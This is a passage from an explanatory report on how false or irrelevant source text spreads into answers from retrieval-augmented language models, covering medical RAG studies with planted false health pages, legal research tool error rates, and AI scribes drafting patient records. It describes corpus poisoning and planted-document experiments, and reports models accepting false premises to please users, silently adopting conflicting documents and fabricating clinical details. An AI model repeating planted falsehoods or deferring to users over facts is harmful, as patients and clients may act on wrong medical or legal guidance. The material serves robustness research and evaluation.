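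Covid news had fewer good passages than Wikipedia. In results from the retriever DPR, the first passage containing the right answer came at rank 8 on average for general questions and at rank 18 for Covid news. GPT-3.5 read only ten passages, so when the prompt included a false passage, it often included no accurate one. Giving the question-answering model FiD more passages did little to reduce the effect of the false ones, and warnings in the prompt or votes among several readers recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

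Some of the documents that GPT-3.5 wrote from memory were correct, especially on subjects that Wikipedia covers well. The figures for the accidental case therefore measure the harm from adding unchecked model writing, which is smaller than the harm from adding a false document every time. All the figures are based on one added document per question, and both reader models are now obsolete.

### False health documents and newer models

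In 2025, newer models still followed false documents about health. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on questions about whether a treatment works. Twenty-two questions concerned Covid-19 and 27 concerned other health topics, such as whether duct tape removes warts. The researchers put the false text in the prompt themselves and presented it as retrieved, so their main experiment tests only how a model uses false documents, not whether a search would find them.

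Some of the documents were real web pages that human assessors had judged accurate or harmful. The rest were false documents that a model had written, some by inverting the facts in an accurate page and others from only the question and the wrong conclusion. The table shows how often each model reached the right conclusion on neutrally worded questions after reading a single document.

| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | Claude 3.5 Haiku, general health | GPT-5, Covid-19 |
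|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 70.4% | 86.3% |
| Accurate web page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Harmful web page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 36.0% | 80.2% |
| Accurate page with facts inverted | 34.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 82.9% |
| False page written from scratch | 4.4% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 31.1% |

Without any document, GPT-5 answered over 80% of the general health questions correctly, so it had the information it needed to reject most of the false pages. After reading a false page written from scratch, it answered less than 3% correctly. It did no better than GPT-4.1 on these questions, but it did better on the Covid-19 questions, where GPT-4.1 scored 19.2% with the same kind of page.

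Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers did more to train models to resist Covid-19 misinformation than to resist errors about everyday remedies. Training text also contains many accurate articles about Covid-19, which could make models more resistant to false claims about it. Under either explanation, a model that rejects well-known myths may still repeat an obscure error.

Pages that a model wrote from scratch were the most misleading, probably because they can argue directly for the wrong answer, without the digressions and qualifications of a real web page. Machine-written style does not explain the effect, since a model's paraphrases of the harmful web pages were less misleading than the originals. GPT-4.1 was right 62.9% of the time after reading a paraphrase, compared with 37.7% after reading a human-written page.

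The percentages for answers without a document are rough because there were few questions. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 81.6% is 66.7% to 96.3%. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged which conclusion each answer reached, and an answer that took no side would have counted as wrong. These uncertainties are too small to explain a fall to 2.6%.

### Other passages, their order and the wording of the question

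Including an accurate document in the same prompt considerably reduces the effect of a false one. Amirshahi and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 general health questions worded to lean towards the truth. When given only a false page written from scratch, it was right 1.7% of the time. When also given an accurate page, it was right 39.1% of the time if the accurate page came first and 45.0% if it came second.

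An accurate page retrieved alongside a false one protects the model more than adding their separate effects would predict. The effects can be added by converting each accuracy *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. With no document, GPT-4.1 was right 92.5% of the time, or 2.5 in log-odds. The accurate page alone raised this by 1.1, and the false page alone lowered it by 6.6. Added together, these give 2.5 + 1.1 − 6.6 = −3.0, or an accuracy of about 5%. The measured accuracy with both pages was around eight times that. The calculation is crude because it applies to averages over many questions, but it suggests that an accurate page does more when a false page is present than it does alone, perhaps by giving the model a reason to question the false one.

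The order of the two pages mattered little. In the comparisons that the researchers quote, the accurate page did six to eight percentage points better when it came second, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

Larger sets of passages gave more extreme results. When eight of ten passages were accurate and two were false, GPT-4.1 was right nearly every time. When the researchers reversed the proportions and used false pages written from scratch, it was right on only 4.35% of general health questions, which amounts to about one question. The larger group always came first in the prompt, so this design cannot separate the effect of numbers from that of order. Numbers were not decisive in every case either. On Covid-19, GPT-4.1 was still right 93.76% of the time when eight of the ten passages were model-written versions of harmful web pages. (Both the 4.35% and the 93.76% come from questions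 that leaned towards the truth.)

Amirshahi and colleagues also used the neural ranker monoT5 to choose the ten passages. False synthetic passages made up 92% of those chosen for Covid-19 and 94% for general health, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral questions fell to 24.9% and 13.0%, respectively. False synthetic documents already made up more than three quarters of the collection. The ranker increased that share, but the result does not show what would happen in an ordinary medical corpus.

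The wording of a question can make a correct answer more or less likely. For a treatment that does not work, one version of the question said "My doctor told me that" the treatment works and asked how. Another mentioned the claim and added, "I don't believe that. Right?" Without any document, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 92.5% of general health questions whose wording suggested the right answer and 66.7% of those whose wording suggested the wrong one. When it was given a harmful web page, these figures fell to 50.9% and 32.6%.

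Amirshahi and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across models, but their results contain exceptions. Given a harmful page about Covid-19, Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better when the question favoured the wrong answer (71.2%) than when it favoured the right one (67.0%). The templates also swap roles when a treatment works, so that the doctor is right and the disbelieving user is wrong. The averages therefore mix deference to a doctor with agreement with the user, and a patient who mentions a doctor may affect the answer differently from one who only sounds sceptical.

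### Passages that are irrelevant or out of date

Retrieved text can lower accuracy even when nobody has planted anything false in it. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine each stage of a typical medical RAG system. They made 80,482 judgements about 200 questions and the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the questions came from patients, and half were in the style of a US medical licensing exam.

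Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained a fact needed for a good answer, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 did. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of that material in its answer.

GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, but most of the retrieved passages it cited were irrelevant. In one answer it cited a study to support its claim that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study was genuine and had used a 400 mg dose, but it had not examined which dose was safe, so the error was the model's own.

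With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that the experts rated factual fell from 68% to 62%. GPT-4o and Llama also left out facts that they had included without retrieval. When no retrieved passage supported an essential fact, Llama included it 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the same questions without retrieval. Retrieved passages can therefore lead a model to omit correct facts even when they don't contradict those facts.

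The experts' figures also suggest how much influence a false page could have. On average, about 3.5 of every 16 passages were relevant, so one false page on the right subject would make up more than a fifth of the relevant evidence. For nearly a third of questions, it would be the only passage that addressed the point.

Stronger models gained less from this kind of retrieval. In a revised version of the study, Kim and colleagues added GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. Ordinary retrieval lowered its accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on five sets of medical questions and by 5.0 points on published clinical cases. The researchers suggest that the strongest models have already learned most of what is in the usual medical collections, so irrelevant passages can only make their answers worse. Retrieval should help more with a new guideline or a hospital's own protocol, which few benchmarks include.

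*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) tested five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of biomedical questions. It concludes that the main limit is how well the model uses evidence, and that the quality of retrieval matters less.

Human-written medical papers also contradict one another, often because newer findings have overturned older ones. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested how such contradictions affect models' answers. They took six standard patient questions about each of 1,476 medicines sold in Australia and searched for research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. Five open models, the largest being Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the questions using the five most similar abstracts, the five that contradicted the others most, or the five that contradicted them least.

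The paper reports that the models scored 18.2% lower on average with contradictory abstracts than with the abstracts most similar to the question, but its results table shows a fall of only 12% to 13%. Most of that fall has little to do with contradiction, because scores were already about 9% lower with the least contradictory abstracts. The researchers chose both the least and most contradictory sets without regard to how well they matched the question, and the average score fell by less than 4% from one to the other.

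The score measures how many words an answer shares with the official leaflet for the medicine. An answer can share most of its words with the leaflet but give the wrong dose, or use different words and be correct. Javadi and colleagues show that conflicting abstracts are common in medical searches, but their work is weak evidence of how often those abstracts lead to wrong answers.

### False claims in the user's own prompt

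In the largest study of medical falsehoods, published in The Lancet Digital Health (2026), Omar and colleagues put false claims directly into the prompt, without retrieval, and recorded whether models accepted them. The researchers used hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance.

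The hospital's statement puts the study at nine models and more than a million prompts, while The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. The rate was almost 47% for the discharge notes and 9% for the Reddit posts.

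Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between 47% and 9% does not establish this, because the two kinds of text contained different claims. Models have probably learned rebuttals to popular myths, which have been debunked many times on the web, but there were no rebuttals to learn for recommendations the researchers had just invented. Isolating the effect of clinical tone would require writing the same false claim as both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

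There is more direct evidence that an appeal to authority in the question affects the answer. Reuters reports that models agreed with false claims more often when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation. Other loaded wording did not necessarily have the same effect. *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary of the study, reports that prompts containing an explicit logical fallacy generally made models better at detecting fallacies than neutral prompts did.

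According to The Lancet, GPT-4o was the model least susceptible to false claims, the worst model accepted 63.6% of them, and models trained for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. Most hospitals would probably expect a medical model to be safer. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

Users can also build a false claim into a request. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain why a drug was better than the same drug under its brand name, with requests like "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol". The models could match the two names almost perfectly when asked, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still complied with all 50 requests. After the researchers added permission to refuse and a reminder to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 and gave the right reason.

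So the models had the knowledge but did not use it until prompted to. They could also fail to use it when a retrieved passage is false, since a RAG prompt normally tells the model to answer from the evidence. But error rates for false claims in requests and in retrieved pages are not interchangeable. The false claim in a request comes from the user, whom developers train models to help. A retrieved page comes from a third party, and a model could learn to give it less weight.

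### Tests of stronger models in 2026

*IRB* (2026) reports the most optimistic recent result, describing frontier models as "already highly reliable readers". All the models it tested did well when the search found the right documents, and "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, handled incorrect passages better than the others. The paper recommends improving the retriever. The retrieval-collapse experiment described earlier also found that GPT-5-nano hardly ever cited the false pages added to its corpus.

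*MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, from the studies it covers. Retrieval improved every model's conclusions. But when the researchers supplied false evidence, all the models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini (both from 2025), built it into fluent, wrong conclusions. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), misleading passages made GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 less accurate but more confident. This increase in confidence was noticeable even when only about a third of the passages were misleading.

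The type of bad passage may explain why these findings differ. A model can easily set aside a passage about the wrong drug, because it does not answer the question. It has much less reason to doubt a fluent page that answers the question with a plausible but wrong dose. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4, on several collections of conflicting documents. The models seldom accepted openly counterfactual claims. They did worst on a set of plausible claims about psychology, where they were also least likely to mention any conflict.

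GPT and Claude kept their stored answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the two open models. When a model followed a conflicting document, it usually showed no sign of having detected the conflict, a pattern the paper calls "silent adoption". Gemini and the open models mentioned conflicts substantially more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so an operator who logs the reasoning could catch some errors that a patient would not see.

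Instructions can change a model's behaviour far more than the choice of model does. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reminded models of an answer they had supposedly given, then supplied a document that conflicted with it. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time when both came in a single message and 84.0% when the test was spread over several turns. For Claude, the rates were 94.2% and 85.1%. Gemini followed the document almost every time by default, but only 11.8% of the time when explicitly instructed to do otherwise.

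Those high rates overstate how readily the models replaced correct answers with false ones. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%, so in many cases there was no correct answer to replace. The instruction that worked on Gemini is also not a complete remedy. A model instructed to rely on its own knowledge would disregard both a false page about a filing deadline and a court's notice that the deadline had changed.

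A fair test would measure how often a model accepts false passages and how often it fails to use true ones, on the same questions. *FutureBench* (2026) is suitable because it pairs each question with a true passage, a false one and one that does not contain the answer, all of similar length and style. Experimenters can change the instructions while keeping the false claim fixed, and check whether a warning that stops a model from accepting false passages also stops it from using true ones.

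### Propagation rates compared

Few of these studies report a propagation rate in the strict sense, so the table gives the closest available figure. For Amirshahi and colleagues, the starting point is accuracy when the model is given an accurate document, which corresponds to a clean corpus. None of the figures is an estimate of how often an ordinary user receives a false answer, and the models tested are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026.

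| Origin of the error | Study | Model and material | Where the text was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* | FiD with DPR, general questions | Searched corpus | Correct answers fell from 49.7% to 47.4% |
| Accidental | Same | GPT-3.5 with BM25, Covid news | Searched corpus | Fell from 32.6% to 19.8% |
| No false text added; many irrelevant passages | Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.4, clinical cases | Retrieved passages | Accuracy 5.0 points lower than without retrieval |
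| Planted | *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* | GPT-3.5 with BM25, general questions | Searched corpus | Correct answers fell from 28.2% to 3.5% |
| Planted | Amirshahi and colleagues | GPT-5, general health, false page written from scratch | Presented as retrieved | Fell from 98.7% to 2.6% |
| Planted | Same | GPT-5, Covid-19, false page written from scratch | Presented as retrieved | Fell from 94.8% to 31.1% |
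| Planted | Same | GPT-4.1, general health, same kind of false page beside an accurate one | Presented as retrieved | Fell from 97.4% to between 39.1% and 45.0% |
| Planted | Omar and colleagues, as reported by Reuters | All models, discharge notes | User's prompt | Accepted almost 47% of false claims |
| Planted, or already circulating as myths | Same | All models, Reddit posts | User's prompt | Accepted 9% |
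| Planted | Chen, Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o, drug names | User's request | Complied with 50 of 50 |

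## Error rates of legal research tools

None of the rates in the table above comes from legal questions. In law, researchers have mostly measured how often tools make errors when searching genuine statutes and judgments. Those error rates are the baseline for measuring how many errors contamination adds, and they are high enough to hide a small increase.

### The Stanford test of Lexis and Westlaw

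*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025) reports a spring 2024 test of three commercial RAG tools on 202 questions. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters, searches only guidance articles by the company's lawyers. Eighty of the questions were general, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistaken premise. The researchers publicly registered the questions before the test, so they could not pick the ones that the tools failed.

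They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

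Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often gave no usable answer. Among complete answers, about 21% from Lexis+ AI, 44% from Westlaw and nearly half from Ask Practical Law AI were hallucinated. GPT-4, which answered without search, hallucinated more often than all three.

Most of the published examples involve real sources. For instance, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* as support for the opposite of what the court held.

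The vendors objected, and Thomson Reuters complained that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into cases and statutes, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The company had refused three requests from the researchers for access to its Westlaw tool. It gave them access after the first results came out, and the Westlaw tool then had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

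Thomson Reuters replied on its blog that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests, and argued that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask. This objection has some force, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not present their rates as an estimate for everyday use. But the reply does not include the company's test questions, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the gap between the two results comes from easier questions.

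LexisNexis replied that its promise was "not perfection" but that its linked citations are free of hallucinations. This means only that the links lead to real documents, which an answer can still misstate. Dahn (2024), who runs product management for Westlaw, argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* for saying "errors" instead of "hallucinations", because people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication.

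### Newer tests of commercial tools

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) covers three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT. Law firms supplied 200 US research questions. Lawyers and librarians marked the answers, collected in July 2025, without knowing which product each came from. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. Lawyers working without generative AI scored lower than all four. For citing relevant and valid sources, the legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT.

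These scores include partial credit, so subtracting them from 100 does not give a hallucination rate. The sample is also self-selected, because Vals AI tests only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders are missing.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the Lexis and Westlaw features that compare the laws of all 50 states. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits. Westlaw's feature was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%, where random guessing would score 50%. Westlaw's wrongly answered yes 596 times, while Lexis's found only 29% of the rules in the answer key. Westlaw's also accepted only 300 characters per query, so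 the researchers had to cut most of the context. STARA, a research tool that some of the same team had helped build, scored 83%.

These are different tasks, so a poor score on 50-state surveys is weak evidence of how a tool performs in ordinary research. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) criticizes evaluations of legal AI for appearing slowly while the products change fast, and for measuring different things. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the Stanford study predates Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. Afane and colleagues tested Protégé, but only on surveys. The 17% to 33% range therefore describes products from 2024, and none of the newer tests provides a comparable figure.

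### Unsupported and contradicted claims

Outsiders cannot inspect the parts of a commercial tool. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) analysed eight systems, each pairing one of two retrievers (BM25 or the dense retriever E5) with one of four readers (Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4o or GPT-5). Each system searched one official text, either the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) in English or Luxembourg's civil code in French. These texts are about as clean as a legal corpus can be. GPT-4 wrote the 317 questions, and a legal expert checked them.

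Software split every answer into single claims and compared each with a reference text. A claim is unsupported if the text neither states it nor rules it out, and contradicted if the text states something incompatible. Contradicted claims are usually more dangerous. The GDPR, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a data breach to the regulator. A claim that the report must go by registered post would be unsupported, and a claim that the limit is 30 days would be contradicted.

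The table gives the share of answers from BM25 with GPT-5, one of the best combinations, that contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The worst combinations, which used Llama, made such a claim in nearly half of their answers. The table's last two rows come from a further 142 questions that another legal expert wrote by hand.

| Questions | Law | Any unsupported or contradicted claim | A contradicted claim |
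|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | GDPR | 20.1% | 10.7% |
| Written by GPT-4 | Civil code | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| Written by an expert | GDPR | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| Written by an expert | Civil code | 33.8% | 19.7% |

Most of the difference between 20.1% and 8.3% comes from the length of the answers. The GDPR answers contained 17.9 claims on average and the civil code answers 7.5, while the error rates per claim were similar (1.5% and 1.2%). If errors were independent, about 24% of the GDPR answers and 9% of the civil code answers would contain at least one error at these rates.

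The second row looks impossible because an answer with a contradicted claim should also count in the wider column, but the narrower column has 28 civil code answers and the wider one has only 14. The same reversal occurs in five of the 16 combinations of system and law.

The researchers' counting method probably explains it. The wider figures match those in the team's earlier paper, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), which counts a claim as hallucinated only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. A claim that one passage supports, but that the software also marks as contradicted, would then be included in the narrower count but not the wider one.

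The software is also bad at recognising contradictions. In the earlier paper, the team compared the software's labels with a legal expert's. The reported accuracy implies that the expert agreed with 8 of the software's 33 contradiction labels for civil code claims and 1 of its 38 for GDPR claims. The software also missed most of the real contradictions. With so many false alarms, the stricter count could easily be too high, although Das and colleagues call it a conservative estimate. The 16.6% is not a reliable measure of the share of answers that misstate the civil code.

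The results on the expert's questions may matter more than this puzzle. On the civil code, the wider rate for BM25 with GPT-5 rose from 8.3% to 33.8% on those questions, moving the system from the lowest rate to one of the highest. Das and colleagues conclude that their overall pattern holds, and the Llama systems did remain weak, but the ranking of the better systems depends on who writes the questions.

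### Questions with a false premise

Sometimes the user's question contains the false rule, perhaps because the user read it in a chatbot's answer. One of the GDPR questions asks how the law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although the law has no such requirement. A good answer has to correct the user first.

Only 13 of the questions that GPT-4 wrote have a false premise, and BM25 with GPT-5 gave no hallucinated claims on any of them. The expert's questions were harder. On the GDPR, the same system's answers contained an unsupported or contradicted claim for 30.8% of false-premise questions, compared with 15.6% of general questions. On the civil code, the rates were 32.3% and 30.8%, so the false premise made almost no difference. GPT-4o with E5 had much lower rates on false-premise questions, at 11.5% for the GDPR and 6.5% for the civil code.

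These rates count an answer as a failure if it correctly denies that the registry exists but adds one unsupported detail. The tables do not separate such answers from those that accept the premise, so the rates do not measure how often the tools accept it.

The Stanford researchers found that the tools did better on questions with false premises than on other questions. When they asked Lexis+ AI for a case showing that government negligence can violate due process, it answered that negligence cannot and cited case law. But these were the only questions on which the researchers also gave credit for a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources.

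A legal research tool can still answer a question about an invented person as if that person were real. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and the tool named a real 2010 case that a different judge had decided.

### Sorting the errors by cause

In the 2024 preprint of the Stanford study, the researchers compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had listed as retrieved. They could not see which passages the model had received, so they partly inferred the causes of the hallucinations. A hallucinated answer can have more than one cause.

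| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

In one example of poor retrieval, Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law from a source about moral turpitude, a different concept. In a reasoning error, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' rights to what they created in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage described an announcement by the company being sued.

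Inapplicable authority includes out-of-date law and law from the wrong place or court. In one case, Westlaw's tool stated an exception found in a 2003 Missouri appeals decision, which the state's supreme court had overruled on that point in 2004. The answer did not cite the decision, which appeared only in the search results below it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool suppresses citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law but keeps the statements it took from them. If so, readers lose the citation that would have led them to the problem.

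The table has no row for a source that was false from the start, such as the withdrawn New Jersey opinion with its invented quotations. Stricter proposals have the same gap. *Position: Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) would require that a cited source exists, supports the claim, applies to the case, is current and has the legal status that the answer gives it. Before its withdrawal, the New Jersey opinion could have passed all five tests as the source for a false description of another case.

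Contamination means false source text written by a model. Deleting every synthetic page from the corpus would not stop a system from finding the wrong passage, misreading the right one or relying on an overruled case. People also produce false sources. Afane and colleagues used an answer key compiled by US Department of Labor lawyers, who had missed self-employment programmes or the laws authorising them in five states. Correcting such omissions raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%, but the team did not make the same correction for Lexis and Westlaw. A system that searched the department's compilation instead of the statutes would repeat its omissions, although the compilation contains no machine-written text.

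The Stanford study cannot measure contamination because the researchers had no clean copy of each database for comparison. Das and colleagues had a clean corpus but added nothing false to it. Their wider count would also miss much of the effect of contamination, since it excludes any claim that a retrieved passage supports. With BM25 and GPT-5, 47.5% of the claims about the GDPR were missing from the reference answer but supported by a relevant passage. Much of this is probably correct extra detail, because the only source was the law itself. A false rule copied from a contaminated page would be counted in the same group.

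### How to measure the legal propagation rate

None of these evaluations measures the legal propagation rate, because none plants a false authority in a legal corpus and checks whether it reaches an answer. *From Process to Evidence* mentions a test that used legal briefs with planted errors, but that test measured how well models verify citations.

A suitable experiment would use a fixed, private copy of one jurisdiction's statutes and court decisions, and several hundred questions whose answers lawyers have confirmed. For each question, the researchers would write a false document and a true one of the same length and style. They would then run the system several times each on the original corpus, the corpus with the true document added, and the corpus with the false one added. Comparing the runs with and without the false document would give the propagation rate and the attributable error.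 The runs with the true document would show whether simply adding a document changes the answers.

The false documents should include invented cases, real opinions with one holding altered, and model-written summaries that state the wrong rule. Researchers should vary how many accurate documents cover the same point of law, and record separately whether the system retrieved the false document and whether its answer followed it.

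Using the same questions in every run matters because the baseline error rate is high. If a system gets a quarter of its answers wrong, its error rates on two different sets of questions could easily differ by several percentage points by chance. Even with matched questions, the sample has to be fairly large. A measured propagation rate of 5% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9% with 200 questions, and about 3% to 7% with 500.

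Academics could run this on public court decisions. Only the publishers could run it on Westlaw and Lexis, using a copy that customers cannot search.

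## Patient records that models both write and read

A healthy London man in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that his medical record contained a false summary written by Annie, an AI tool his GP practice used to process incoming documents. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis around that time. The summary omitted the tonsillitis, listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". According to the NHS, a staff member had noticed the mistakes and started a corrected version, but accidentally saved the original. That summary presumably led to the screening invitation.

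The error was accidental, and no other source contradicted it. Thousands of pages give the weekly schedule for methotrexate, but only this man's record could show whether he had diabetes.

### How a draft becomes a source

An AI scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then has a language model draft the note. A clinician edits and signs the draft, which then stays in the patient's record. Months later, another model may read the note to summarise the record for a new doctor or to draft a discharge letter, and that text goes into the record too. A developer may also train a new model on the hospital's notes. Readers of a signed note often cannot tell which words a model wrote.

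Doctors already use AI to both write and read patient records. In a 2026 survey of 1,692 American physicians, described in Becker's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years*, 30% used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% for visit notes, charts or billing codes, and 28% to summarise charts. Doximity, a network for doctors, found that 29% of the physicians it surveyed in January 2026 used AI scribes or similar voice tools, up from 20% in April 2025. In Australia more than 40% of doctors use scribes, according to a Digital Rights Watch report cited in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (Cullen, 2026). The share of notes that models draft could be much higher or lower than these shares of doctors.

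### Error rates of AI-drafted notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at a Californian health system in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts. In 18% of those drafts the scribe had omitted something the physician would have included, and 11.5% contained something nobody had said. Errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected appeared in 5.3% of the checked drafts. One was a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

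*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested newer products. Three commercial scribes produced 565 notes from the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations, mostly in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each important one, and a third model settled disagreements. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. The scribes had no access to a patient record, so they sometimes made up a name, a sex or a date. Excluding those errors, the rate was 24.8%.

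Some of the errors would be dangerous in a real record. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

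The rate depends on what a reviewer counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a fifth of the notes under different standards, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians who checked samples agreed with 32 of 33 confirmed errors, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they checked to be real. Either the strict standard misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept whatever a reviewer flags.

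Hallucination rates look much lower per sentence than per note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a clinician review of nearly 13,000 sentences, of which 1.47% were hallucinated. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucinated sentence.

Doctors also make mistakes when they write notes themselves, so AI doesn't account for all of these errors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of physician-written notes on the same visits. However, the reviewers answered only one yes-or-no question about hallucination, and the vendor was evaluating its own product.

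Government approval does not guarantee that an AI scribe is accurate. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) examined how the province had approved 20 scribes for doctors to buy. Each vendor had processed the same two simulated recordings. Nine of the 20 scribes fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Accuracy counted for 4% of the score that decided approval, and a vendor could get zero for it and still pass.

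A scribe may also copy someone else's error. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes listened to simulated consultations that contained 20 mistakes by an interpreter. One scribe copied 11 of them into its notes and the other copied 12. They copied 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes in translating the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in translating the clinician's. This may be because the scribes could use the clinician's original English to correct the interpreter, but not the patient's language.

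### What gets past the signature

Clinicians change little in a scribe's draft before they sign it. Across 960 notes in the Californian pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Some of those notes needed no changes, since the physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed. But these figures do not show how many errors remained in the signed notes, which is what matters to later readers.

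Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. A doctor can see a false sentence and delete it, but *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* points out that noticing a missing one requires recalling the consultation from memory. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in models acting as judges, which could check what a note contained but did little better than chance at identifying what it had left out.

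*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, that patients are often the ones who notice the scribes' errors. One test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. An AI scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told they had the condition.

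### An unsupported diagnosis in one note

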